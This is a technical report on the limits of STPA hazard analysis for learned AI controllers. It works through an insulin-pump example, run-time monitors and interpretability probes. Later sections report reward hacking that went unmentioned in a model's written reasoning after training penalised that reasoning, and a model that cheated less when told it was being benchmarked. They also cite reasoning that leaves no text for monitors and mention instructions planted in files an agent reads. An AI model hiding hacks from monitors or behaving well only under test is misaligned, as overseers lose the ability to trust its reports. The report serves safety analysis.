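# Limits of applying STPA's unsafe control action analysis to learned AI systems

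## How STPA finds unsafe control actions, and Dobbe's case for using it on AI

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before building it. The analyst describes the system as controllers acting on processes, as a pilot acts on an aircraft, then identifies when each controller's actions would be dangerous and why it might take them anyway. STPA is used in aerospace, car-making, defence and medicine. Vernacchia (2025) reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked for five years on SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which specifies the terms, the steps and the documents each step must produce.

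STPA was developed for software written line by line and for people following procedures. A learned controller, typically a neural network, gets its behaviour from training rather than written rules. Nobody wrote down its assumptions or goals, and it is an open question how much of STPA still works when a system includes a learned controller.

### STAMP and the four steps

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Older techniques such as fault tree analysis look for components that break and for the chain of events that follows. In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour and need not involve a broken component. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method, illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where it is hard to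 name a part that failed. The craft's landing legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

The analysis has four steps.

The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. The analyst lists the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, and then the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A chemical plant that has released toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from the town. Analysts separate hazards from losses because designers can influence the release but not the wind. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent the hazard.

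The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback. Each controller contains a process model, which is its internal picture of the process it controls, and a control algorithm, which is the rule that turns that picture, its feedback and its goals into actions. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of a process model "beliefs" for both people and machines, so in their sense a brake computer whose stored state is "in flight" has a belief about the aircraft.

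In the third step the analyst goes through the control actions one by one and looks for unsafe control actions, or UCAs. A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways:

- the controller does not give it when the situation requires it;
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous, or gives too much, too little or the wrong direction of it;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
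- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long, which applies only to actions that have a duration.

Leveson and Thomas hold that these four types are provably complete, but the quality of the list of situations to consider under each type depends on the analyst. A written UCA has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context, and a link to the hazard. The context matters most because an action that was unsafe in every context would never have been included in the design. The analyst therefore has to state the actual conditions that make the action unsafe. "Brakes during a normal takeoff" gives a proper context, but "brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a mistake because it mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause.

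The analyst identifies causes in the fourth step, by writing loss scenarios. Some scenarios explain why a controller would issue an unsafe action: a hardware failure, a bad control algorithm, an unsafe instruction from another controller, or a process model that does not match reality. Others explain why a safe action might not take effect, for example because a valve sticks after the controller sends the command.

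### A learned controller that doses insulin

In a hypothetical insulin device, a sensor under the skin of a person with type 1 diabetes reports glucose every few minutes, a neural network uses the readings to set the infusion rate, and a pump delivers the insulin. The example is not far-fetched, since *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) includes an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning among its three case studies.

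The losses are the harms caused by very low glucose (seizure, unconsciousness, death) and by high glucose over time, such as eye damage. Two hazards lead to these losses: the patient has more active insulin than their glucose level can safely allow (H-1), or less than they need (H-2). To dose well, the controller must have the five variables of its process model right: the glucose level, its trend, the amount of insulin still active from earlier doses, whether the patient has recently eaten, and whether the sensor reading is valid. An engineer could find most of these variables in a conventional controller's code. For the network, they are at this stage only the analyst's statement of what the controller would need to represent.

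The examples below show one UCA of each type for the control action "infuse insulin." N is a limit that clinicians would have to set.

| Type | Controller and control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1, not given | The dosing controller does not infuse insulin | while glucose is above target and rising, and little earlier insulin is still active | H-2 |
| UCA-2, given | The dosing controller infuses insulin | while glucose is below target and falling | H-1 |
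| UCA-3, wrong time | The dosing controller raises the infusion more than N minutes late | after the patient has begun a large meal | H-2 |
| UCA-4, wrong duration | The dosing controller keeps the infusion raised too long | when glucose is back at target and the insulin already active will lower it further | H-1 |

The contexts resemble those in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), which combines glucose, active insulin and the rates of change of both to define when a pump command is unsafe. Inverting each row gives a constraint on the controller. From UCA-2, for example, the controller must not infuse insulin while glucose is below target and falling. The four rows describe the patient's body and the pump, and writing them required no knowledge of how the network works. At first sight, the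 third step therefore seems to apply in the same way whether engineers wrote the controller or trained it.

The inside of the controller starts to matter in the fourth step. Suppose the patient rolls over in their sleep and lies on the sensor. Pressure on the tissue lowers the reading although blood glucose is normal. The controller's process model now contains two false beliefs, that glucose is low and that the sensor is valid. Given those beliefs, it is sensible to stop the infusion. The patient's glucose then rises above its target while the pump is stopped, which is UCA-1.

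Clinicians have seen this happen with automated pumps already in use. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a case report on a child with type 1 diabetes, describes repeated false low readings caused by pressure on the sensor. After these readings, the system cut or suspended insulin, and glucose frequently rebounded. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* notes the opposite error, in which a sensor that reads far too high can lead to too much insulin and so to H-1.

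### The seven lessons

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology with a background in control engineering, argued for bringing this tradition to AI in a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, counts as the "AI system" not just the model but also the people who work with it and the institutions around it, and denies that design choices on the model alone can make such a system safe. He arranges the argument as seven lessons from Leveson's work:

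1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. Accidents involve the whole social and technical system, and chains of events describe them badly.
3. There may be better ways to understand risk than probabilistic analysis.
4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment.
5. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.
6. Systems drift towards higher risk, in ways that designers can predict and operators can watch for.
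7. Blame is the enemy of safety.

Lessons one, three and five bear most directly on unsafe control actions.

A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, but safety depends on how the components and their surroundings behave together. Dobbe's example is predictive policing. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs satisfy some measure of fairness, but officers who already over-police certain neighbourhoods will still make more arrests there, and developers may train the next model on those arrest records. Testing the model by itself would not reveal the problem. Similarly, the insulin controller may compute exactly the right dose for the number it receives on the night in question, and the system can still be unsafe. A system can also be safe when one of its components is unreliable. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*,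 gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation, which are often wrong. Flying is safe regardless, because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

Because of the third lesson, Dobbe asks for constraints where AI developers usually offer low failure probabilities. Training a model to score well on an objective can make unsafe outputs rarer, but it cannot rule them out, and the objective combines many different dangerous situations into a single number without specifying any of them. Methods for building constraints into training existed in theory in 2022, but Dobbe saw none that was workable at scale. He therefore recommends that designers expect the model to fail and focus on what surrounds it, such as fail-safe mechanisms and guarantees from control theory.

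The fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, shows the kind of constraint Dobbe has in mind. The car's automation could not identify a truck crossing its path, and its design let the driver disengage for long stretches. He concludes that the vision system must either be able to detect such a predictable event or be used only in conditions where its errors cannot create a hazard.

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence of how well a constraint outside the controller works. They turned twelve UCA-style rules into a monitor around an insulin controller. The monitor sees only sensor values and pump commands, and overrides any command that breaks a rule. When they injected faults into two conventional controllers running on 20 simulated patients, the monitor predicted hazards better than the alternatives they compared. It prevented 54 per cent of the hazards, using a deliberately crude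 corrective action. They also assumed that the sensor data were sound, so the monitor can't catch a false reading caused by a patient lying on the sensor. These results suggest that even when a constraint specifies what must never happen, someone still has to measure how often enforcement succeeds. Dobbe's criticism of hiding hazards inside a training objective holds, but it does much less to show that a designer could do without failure rates.

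The fifth lesson concerns requirements. Dobbe quotes Leveson's claim that nearly all serious accidents involving software over some twenty years resulted from flawed requirements, and hardly any from coding errors; the worst cases arise when "nobody understands what the software should do". The lander is a clear example, because its code did what the requirements specified. Dobbe attributes much of the problem to outsourcing, which separates the people who write the software from those who know the physical process and those who will live with the results. He also points to what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. No physical material limits what software can do, so designs keep growing until the people who are supposed to understand them no longer can.

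Leveson made the claim in 2012 about handwritten software. Dobbe extends it to large language models, which he calls "unsafe by design" because they are complex and lack enforceable safety requirements. This is an argument by analogy, though a reasonable one. No programmer translates requirements into code for a learned controller, so there are even fewer chances to notice a missing requirement. The nearest equivalent is the training objective, and people disagree about whether a wrong objective counts as a control flaw.

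### Four conditions for control

To replace the probabilistic view, Dobbe takes from Leveson four conditions that any controller has to meet:

- **Goal:** it has objectives and safety constraints to enforce.
- **Action:** it can affect the state of the system.
- **Observability:** it can find out that state through feedback and measurement.
- **Model:** it is or contains a model of the process, and a human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

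He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and lost their homes, and there were suicides. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that a risk classification system had contributed. On Dobbe's reading, the system informed decisions about families (action) using illegitimate inputs (observability), with no representation of what a wrong decision would do to them (model) and no safeguards (goal). He argues that if the designers had modelled how a false accusation would affect a household's money and health, they could have formulated a constraint against unjustified condemnation, including proper ways to appeal.

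This diagnosis is persuasive but brief. The action condition seems out of place in a list of what went wrong, since the system did have the power to affect families. The other three conditions are where control broke down. The diagnosis also stops short of STPA. An analyst following the Handbook would go on to write an unsafe control action such as "the benefits office classifies a family as fraudulent while the family has claimed honestly", link it to a hazard, and then ask what in the office's procedures, data or software could cause it.

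Dobbe uses "process model" for the entire four-condition description of a controller and its process. The Handbook uses it only for the controller's internal representation, which roughly corresponds to Dobbe's fourth condition. This report uses the Handbook's meaning from here on. The difference matters for a neural network because engineers can write a complete process model in Dobbe's sense, as a design document, without knowing anything about the network's process model in the Handbook's sense.

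### What the chapter leaves open, and Dobbe's position in 2025

Dobbe recommends STPA in a short passage under the fifth lesson, and he reproduces the four types of unsafe action. The chapter contains no worked UCA analysis of a learned model, so it doesn't show how to fill in the context for an image classifier, or what to write in the process model when the controller is a network. Dobbe calls it "naive" to think that the strategies can be applied straightforwardly, because the flexibility of AI systems and the ways they fail make it hard to formulate process models and control structures that work. He also warns that whoever draws up the formal model exercises power over the people in it, and asks that those at risk be included in the process. Worked analyses came later, from Rismani and colleagues and in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which goes through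 the same four types for frontier AI and finds several UCAs for each control action.

In February 2025, Dobbe published a policy brief responding to the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published the week before. He starts from the same premises as in his 2022 chapter. He objects that the report defines safety by a model's outputs and so confuses it with reliability, and he welcomes its mention of system safety but regrets that the executive summary leaves it out. His conclusion is stronger than in the chapter, which called applying system safety to AI a complex task and said evidence from it might help people decide when to use AI at all. The brief calls generative AI the epitome of the curse of flexibility and "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and argues that unsafe outputs cannot be ruled out at the level of the model. For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe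 now thinks a simpler model that engineers can analyse may be the more logical choice.

That advice is in tension with his first lesson. If a system can be safe with unreliable parts, then an inscrutable network might be tolerable too, provided that the system around it contains its errors, and Dobbe allows for this in the brief. But designers can contain the errors only if they can anticipate them well enough. They have a fair chance with an insulin pump, which has one control action and a handful of relevant variables, and a much poorer one with a general-purpose model that people may put to almost any use. The brief includes no UCA analysis to show where between those two cases an inscrutable network stops being tolerable.

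## Process models that cannot be read from a neural network

Even the insulin pump, the easier of those two cases, becomes hard to analyze in the fourth step of STPA. The analyst can write the unsafe control actions without looking inside the network, but a loss scenario usually compares the controller's process model with the actual state of the process, so the analyst has to find out what that model contained.

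In a conventional controller, an engineer writes a formula for active insulin. If the code assumes that insulin fades evenly over three hours, it stores 1.3 units as still active two hours after a patient receives 4 units. If insulin actually lasts four hours in this patient, 2 units are still active, and the controller may keep the infusion raised too long (UCA-4). An analyst can find the variable, compare its value with a better estimate and trace the error to the three-hour constant.

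A trained network that receives the same history of readings and doses has no such variable. Whatever it has learned about active insulin is spread across thousands of weights, mixed with everything else it has learned, and its developers never explicitly designed it to keep an estimate. It may compute something close to the textbook quantity, or it may rely on a shortcut, such as how long glucose has been falling, that works for most patients on most days. If it relies on such a shortcut, the analyst has no estimate of active insulin to check.

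The analyst can still detect the error by comparing the controller's outputs for two records with identical glucose readings, one showing a dose of 4 units two hours ago and the other showing none. A controller that tracks active insulin should give less to the first patient. If it gives both the same dose, something is wrong, but the test doesn't show which part is at fault. The network may have no usable estimate of active insulin, which is a flaw in the process model, or it may have one and give it too little weight, which is a flaw in the control algorithm. Training on more varied simulated patients might fix the first flaw, and a heavier training penalty for low glucose might fix the second. The network's opacity therefore hinders diagnosis more than detection, although detection also depends on someone thinking to try that pair of records.

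### Analysing the layers and the training process

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to extend STPA into the network. Qi and colleagues first surveyed how analysts had used the method on systems that contain machine learning. A keyword search found 144 papers, of which they kept 31, published between 2015 and 2023 and mostly about vehicles, ships and robots. All 31 treated the learned component as a single box, and only two modelled its development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues considered both to be gaps, because the cause of a failure may be in the data, the architecture or the training run, where nobody could see it by watching the finished system.

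DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for each stage of development, in which the developers are the controllers, and for the layers inside the network. The test case was an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. Its network estimates the future reward of each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. An ordinary STPA of the brake in operation shows that the component might fail to give the correct signal. With DeepSTPA, the analyst also looks inside the network and lists problems such as a layer that scans the input too coarsely and loses information, or a gap between the estimated reward and the true one. The analyst also lists errors by developers, such as leaving a goal out of the reward function or choosing the wrong training settings.

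The development loops are the more useful half to analyze because developers have procedures and documents, and an analyst can ask them what they assumed. For the insulin pump, one entry could be that the development team releases the controller after training it only on accurate sensor readings, when patients will wear the sensor in bed, where readings can be inaccurate. This entry has a controller, an action and a context, and it leads to H-2. The analyst can explain it without access to the weights.

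The entries for the layers are weaker. A coarse layer is not a control action, and the entry names no context in which it is unsafe. Under the Handbook's rules, it should be listed as a possible cause, not as an unsafe control action. An analyst who knows that a layer discards detail also still doesn't know what the network believes, such as whether it registered the pedestrian. The reward estimate comes closest to a belief, because the network produces that number and developers can compare it with the reward that simulated drives earn. But it rates an action and does not describe the road. A competent developer might have adopted the remedies that Qi and colleagues derive for it, such as more varied training data and extra reward signals, without any hazard analysis.

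There is little evidence that DeepSTPA works better than STPA. Qi and colleagues compared it with another team's STPA of an emergency brake and did the rating themselves. They rated DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards and causes as comprehensive and STPA's as partial, but they also rated DeepSTPA high on cost and difficulty and STPA low. They report no trial in which independent analysts used both methods on the same system, so the extra cost is more credible than the improvement in coverage. At least one later study has also analysed development. Ayvali's 2025 study applied STPA while an AI system was being developed, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

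### Bounding the network with a monitor

A year before DeepSTPA, a team led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory took the opposite approach and applied STPA without looking inside the network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A separate monitor between the network and the flight controls receives the network's command and the positions and motion of both aircraft, then passes on the closest command that satisfies the safety constraints. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

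The monitor's rule is short enough to write down. Engineers define a function *h* of the aircraft's state that is zero or positive whenever the state is safe, for instance the distance between the aircraft minus the minimum separation. At each time step the monitor chooses the command *u* that minimises

‖*u*(desired) − *u*‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* would change under that command, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. Suppose α(*h*) is one tenth of *h* per second. With 500 feet to spare, the gap may shrink by up to 50 feet per second. With 100 feet to spare it may shrink by 10, and at the minimum separation it may not shrink at all. (A realistic *h* must also allow for aircraft that are closing too fast to stop in time.) Nothing in the calculation refers to the network's weights.

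The study's loss scenarios cover the conventional monitor in much more detail than the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues give nine explanations for an unsafe command from the monitor, including a faulty position report, a mismatch of units and a wrongly specified separation distance. They give only one for an unsafe command from the network, which is that training did not consider safety constraints. The only remedies they recommend for the network are penalties during training, or training with the monitor switched on.

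The missing explanations matter less if the monitor blocks dangerous commands whatever their cause. Without anyone needing to know what the network had computed, an insulin monitor could use a written formula to calculate active insulin from the pump's own dose record, and cut the infusion when 2 units are still active and glucose is back at target. The designers would in effect have put a readable process model back into the system, alongside the network's unreadable one.

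That second process model must be correct, but in the flight test it depends on the same state reports that the network receives, so a bad report can cause errors in both. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot in that case, because the pilot can look out of the window. A patient sleeping on the glucose sensor has no similar backup. The rule also requires a prediction of how the state will respond to a command, and engineers can predict an aircraft's response far better than a patient's response to insulin, which changes with exercise and illness.

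The monitor has no information about some dangers, such as the turbulent wake behind the lead aircraft. Avoiding that wake depends on the network's training and the safety pilot. The study describes a planned flight test, so it provides design requirements but no data on how often such a monitor succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues ask designers to set acceptable rates for missed interventions and false alarms.

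### Looking for the beliefs inside

A more direct approach is to search for the process model in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model fitted to predict some quantity from the activations. For the insulin controller, the analyst would run the network on simulated patients, record the activations, and fit a probe to predict the amount of active insulin, using the true values that the simulator supplies at every moment. If the probe's predictions are also accurate for new patients, information about active insulin is present in the network.

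Even if a probe can recover an estimate of the active dose from a network's activations, the network may not use that estimate. A network that receives the dose history will carry traces of it whether or not they affect the infusion, and a probe can combine those traces into an estimate that the network never forms. To test whether the network uses the estimate, the analyst must change the activations so that the probe reads 4 units instead of 1, leave everything else alone, and see whether the network cuts the infusion as a controller that believed 4 units were active should. If it does, the analyst has found something close to a variable in written code, and could write a loss scenario in which the network represented 1 unit while 2 were active, causing the excess dose. If the infusion stays the same, the estimate is probably a by-product that the network doesn't use to set the infusion.

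Even a successful probe would cover only the variables the analyst thought to look for, in the conditions the simulator includes. A probe for sensor validity, fitted to simulated sensors that fail in familiar ways, might give a confident but wrong answer when a body presses on a real sensor. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Hobbs and colleagues tried to recover a network's process model in this way. Barrett and colleagues consider interpretability better suited to development than to operation, where they expect monitoring to focus on the AI's behaviour and the system around it. Used only during development, a probe could help an analyst write a better loss scenario, but it could not warn anyone when a sensor fails in operation.

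### Written reasoning as a substitute

Process models seem easier to read in large language models, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. For example, an agent might write that the tests check only one file, so it will edit that file, which states both a belief and a plan. OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a second model that reads this reasoning can be far better at catching reward hacking than one that sees only actions and outputs. In reward hacking, a model exploits the grading without doing the task as intended.

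In STPA's terms, a model's written reasoning is feedback about the controller, and like a cockpit instrument, it can be wrong. Training can make it so. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent, while hacking-associated features of its solutions became 26 per cent more common. Hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent of all hacks. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer included in the grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, which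 suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

Anyone counting mentions of hacking in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. The reasoning still had some value, since it mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end, but an analyst who has only the text cannot tell how much is missing.

Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An analyst could write this policy as a safety constraint on the development loop, under which the training team must not penalise reasoning text that others rely on for monitoring. The breach also has an ordinary loss scenario, in which the team was wrong about what the penalty covered. DeepSTPA's development loops are therefore useful here, for a kind of system that Qi and colleagues did not study.

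Design choices may also leave less text for a monitor to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), relaying press reports, describes "recurrent depth", a technique that lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual sequential reasoning. Any computation done this way leaves no text for a monitor to inspect, and the insulin controller produces no text at all.

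### The comparison with human controllers

Barrett and colleagues answer the whole objection by arguing that STPA has always dealt with controllers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, because it has always dealt with people. They point out that humans and AI systems are both "grown", both use very large neural networks that are hard to inspect, and both can deceive. Analysts have even applied STPA to companies, where a chief executive directs thousands of people whose combined abilities far exceed the executive's own.

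When an STPA analyst writes that a flight crew believed the autopilot was on, that belief is a hypothesis inferred from displays, procedures and what crews say afterwards. Its purpose is to suggest a safeguard, and it can serve that purpose without being confirmed. An alarm that sounds when insulin has been off for too long is useful even if no one ever confirms how the neural network represented the sensor's state. For many loss scenarios, a plausible false belief is therefore enough to identify a safeguard.

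Plausible flaws in the process model are harder to find when the controller is a neural network than when it is a person. Analysts can guess how a display will mislead a pilot because they share the pilot's senses and much of the pilot's common sense, and can interview other pilots. These advantages don't help much when a network has learned a shortcut that no person would think of using.

Barrett and colleagues also did not test the reply on a learned controller. In their framework, a human is the controller and the AI is part of the process the human controls. Automated AI controllers are out of scope. The process model is therefore the human's understanding of the AI, which may be wrong about the AI's capabilities or goals, and an analyst can ask the human about it. For the insulin pump, the analyst would ask whether the clinic knows that the network misjudges active insulin after a large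 dose. This is a sensible question, but the clinic cannot know about the misjudgement until someone discovers it.

Barrett and colleagues also concede that AI may differ from people in speed, optimisation pressure and how far deception can scale. Speed hardly matters for the pump, whose readings arrive every few minutes, but it matters a great deal for a software agent that can issue hundreds of commands before its supervisor has read the first. Barrett and colleagues note that a controller who cannot react in time has to predict, and that predictions about a complex AI may be poor. A supervisor who must predict needs a more accurate picture of the AI than one who can watch and correct, so opacity is a bigger problem when the AI is faster.

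Optimisation pressure weakens the comparison further. People who expect punishment also learn to leave things out of their reports, which is one good reason for Dobbe's lesson that blame is the enemy of safety. But an employee who does this usually still remembers what happened and may tell a colleague, whereas training changes the process that produces the report. In the Google run, a misdirected penalty more than tripled the share of hacks that went unmentioned, although nobody intended to teach concealment.

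In a small experiment relevant to deception, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent). peralice calls the work tentative, and results from one environment cannot show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Human staff also behave better during an audit, but an auditor who interviews a whole department has a fair chance that someone will disclose misconduct. Questioning more copies of a model doesn't offer the same chance, because they all have the same weights and, given the same prompt, the same tendency to behave well under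 test.

Identical weights also make unintentional errors harder to detect, even in an insulin pump. Ten nurses who misjudge active insulin will do so in different ways, and comparing their charts may expose the worst errors. Ten thousand pumps running the same network would all make the same error in the same situation, so comparing the pumps would not reveal it.

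## Contexts that cannot be listed and behaviour that varies or changes

If comparing pumps cannot reveal an error they all share, someone has to anticipate the situation that triggers it. In STPA, such situations belong among the contexts in the third step, and for a small system an analyst can go through every possible context.

### Context tables

John Thomas, who co-wrote the Handbook, sets out the procedure in a chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013). The analyst takes one control action, lists the process model variables that affect its safety, gives each variable a few values, and writes a row for every combination, so that each row is a context. For each context, the analyst then decides whether giving the action would lead to a hazard, and whether withholding it would.

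Thomas's example is a controller that opens the doors of a subway train. Four variables matter: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is aligned with a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. Each variable has two values, so there are 16 contexts. For a failure to open the doors, Thomas reduces the 16 contexts to six rows. Keeping the doors shut on a moving train is safe whatever the other variables are, so one row covers eight contexts.

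Filling in the rows also raises questions that people tend to miss, such as what the doors should do if a fire starts while the train is moving. Thomas looks for the answer outside the door controller, suggesting that passengers could escape to the next car while the brakes stop the train. The values must also cover every possibility, so those for a door must include "partly open" as well as "open" and "closed".

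For the insulin controller, each of the five variables could take three values. Glucose is below, at or above target, and it is falling, steady or rising. There is little, some or much active insulin. The patient has recently eaten nothing, a small meal or a large one, and the sensor reads correctly, too low or too high. That makes 3⁵ = 243 contexts, or 972 cells for one action checked in four ways. These three rows concern giving insulin:

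| Glucose | Trend | Active insulin | Recent meal | Sensor | Hazard if given? | Contexts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below target | falling | doesn't matter | doesn't matter | doesn't matter | yes (H-1) | 27 |
| at target | falling | much | none | doesn't matter | yes (H-1) | 3 |
| above target | rising | little | doesn't matter | doesn't matter | no, at a suitable dose | 9 |

Analysts don't have to fill all 972 cells by hand. Thomas reports success with tables of hundreds of rows filled from a few rules, and software can flag rows that no rule covers or on which two rules conflict. The sensor column is also redundant as long as the glucose column means the patient's true glucose, because a bad reading then affects only whether the controller is likely to make a mistake, not whether insulin is dangerous. Without that column, 81 contexts remain. Adding exercise as a variable with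 three values would triple that number, but the method would still be practical for the pump.

### When the context is open text

Suppose a company uses a language model agent to tidy its file storage. The agent reads a request, looks through files and calls tools, one of which runs any command the agent writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 fragments. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to list.

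Not knowing what the table's columns should be is a bigger difficulty for the analyst than the table's size. Physiology determines which variables matter to an insulin dose, whereas any sentence in any file could matter to an agent's action. One file might contain a note that a folder holds the only copy of the accounts, and another might contain instructions planted by an outsider. The control actions are just as hard to list, because "run a command" covers every possible command. Adding the value "anything else" would make every column complete, but the analyst would learn nothing from it.

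STPA's defenders can reply that the method works downward from hazards and doesn't need the list of contexts. Thomas's table has a single column for "emergency", defined as any condition that requires evacuation, and doesn't yet separate fire, smoke and toxic gas. Similarly, an analyst who starts from the hazard "the company loses data it needs" can write the unsafe control action as "the agent deletes data while someone still needs it and no backup exists". Its two variables give four contexts, and it covers the accounts however the note about them is worded.

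The reply works for writing the UCA, and it can lead to a real safeguard, such as a storage system that refuses to delete anything without a backup. But the detail is harder to fill in. Under "emergency", Thomas can list particular fire, smoke and gas sensors, and engineers can write a rule that decides from their readings whether there is an emergency. They have no such rule for deciding from a file's contents whether someone still needs it. The agent has to judge that for itself, so the hard part of the table is left to the learned controller. Testing also becomes less informative. A tester who has tried the agent on payroll records and holiday photographs has covered the abstract row, but still doesn't know what the agent will do with a folder named "old" that a court has ordered the company to keep.

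### Leveson on intractable systems

Erik Hollnagel, a safety theorist, makes the related argument that some systems are "intractable", meaning that their principles of functioning are only partly known and that they change before anyone can finish describing them. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that this cannot be true of engineered safety-critical systems, because people design them on known principles. An aircraft would not be safe for passengers if nobody knew why it stays in the air.

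That answer doesn't apply to learned controllers. Developers know a network's architecture and how they trained it, but not the principles by which it chooses a dose or a command. Leveson argues in the same passage that if engineers cannot understand a system they designed, an operator has little chance of reacting correctly when something unexpected happens. Leveson was not writing about neural networks, but the argument suggests that their operators would face the same problem. This supports Dobbe's 2025 preference for simpler models more than it supports using STPA on complex ones.

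Leveson's comments on financial markets, one of Hollnagel's examples, are more encouraging. Exchanges have procedures, some automated, that halt trading when panic appears to have set in. A halt needs only a measurable sign of danger, so nobody has to list the causes of panic. The rule against deleting files without a backup works the same way.

### Variation between runs

People who complain that AI is unpredictable often conflate three problems: an agent may act differently each time, change after the analysis, or do something nobody planned. STPA handles some of these better than others.

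A learned controller can be deterministic. For example, an insulin network with fixed weights can give the same dose every time it receives the same input. Language model agents, however, usually choose their words partly at random. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes this randomness, and randomness in the agent's environment, from ambiguous instructions and from differences in the plans an agent adopts.

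A rare UCA is still a UCA, because the definition does not include frequency. Deleting the only copy of the accounts is unsafe whether the agent does it every time or once in a thousand times. Leveson says much the same about performance in general in *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, where she writes that variation is a safety concern only when it goes outside safe boundaries.

What changes is how engineers check the constraint. They can sometimes prove that written code never sends a certain command in a certain state, but with a controller that varies they usually have to take samples. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of violating the constraint, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent actions is

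1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63 per cent.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate in one context is below 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 trials without a violation. Covering all 243 of the pump's contexts would take about 730,000 trials, which is feasible in a simulator. Testers cannot list the file agent's contexts, so they cannot calculate a total for it.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because variation tends to cluster in particular tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a mid-range coding model, chosen because it was unsteady enough to show variation. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet of 32 test points, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied on 18 to 46 per cent of 50 repeated tasks,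 depending on the model. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet, the least steady model, passed 24 at least once but only 12 in all five runs. Results were steadier in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, with 82.5 per cent of 280 pairings of model and task having the same outcome in all five runs.

An average violation rate of 0.1 per cent could therefore mean no violations in most contexts and violations half the time in a few. Testers would have to measure the rate in each context, which again requires knowing the contexts.

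These studies mostly count successes, but an agent can complete a task by an unsafe route or fail at it harmlessly. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closer to what STPA needs because it compares the actions themselves, over ten runs of each of 19 tasks. The sequence of tool calls was fairly consistent, scoring 0.87, but the details within the calls scored only 0.69. The lower consistency in the details is a problem for hazard analysts, because a control structure would show "order medication" as the action, while the danger is often in the dose. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) notes that an earlier study of clinical agents reran each task three times and compared success, but not the values the agents had written into the records.

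### Changes after the analysis

An STPA describes a system at one moment, and Leveson treats later change as a normal part of safety work, in which people must keep checking that the assumptions behind the analysis still hold. In one case in Leveson's paper, a nurse had never needed to give a certain drug before surgery. A new type of operation required it, but nobody told the nurse, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was to give it. The omission happened three times before investigators examined the whole system.

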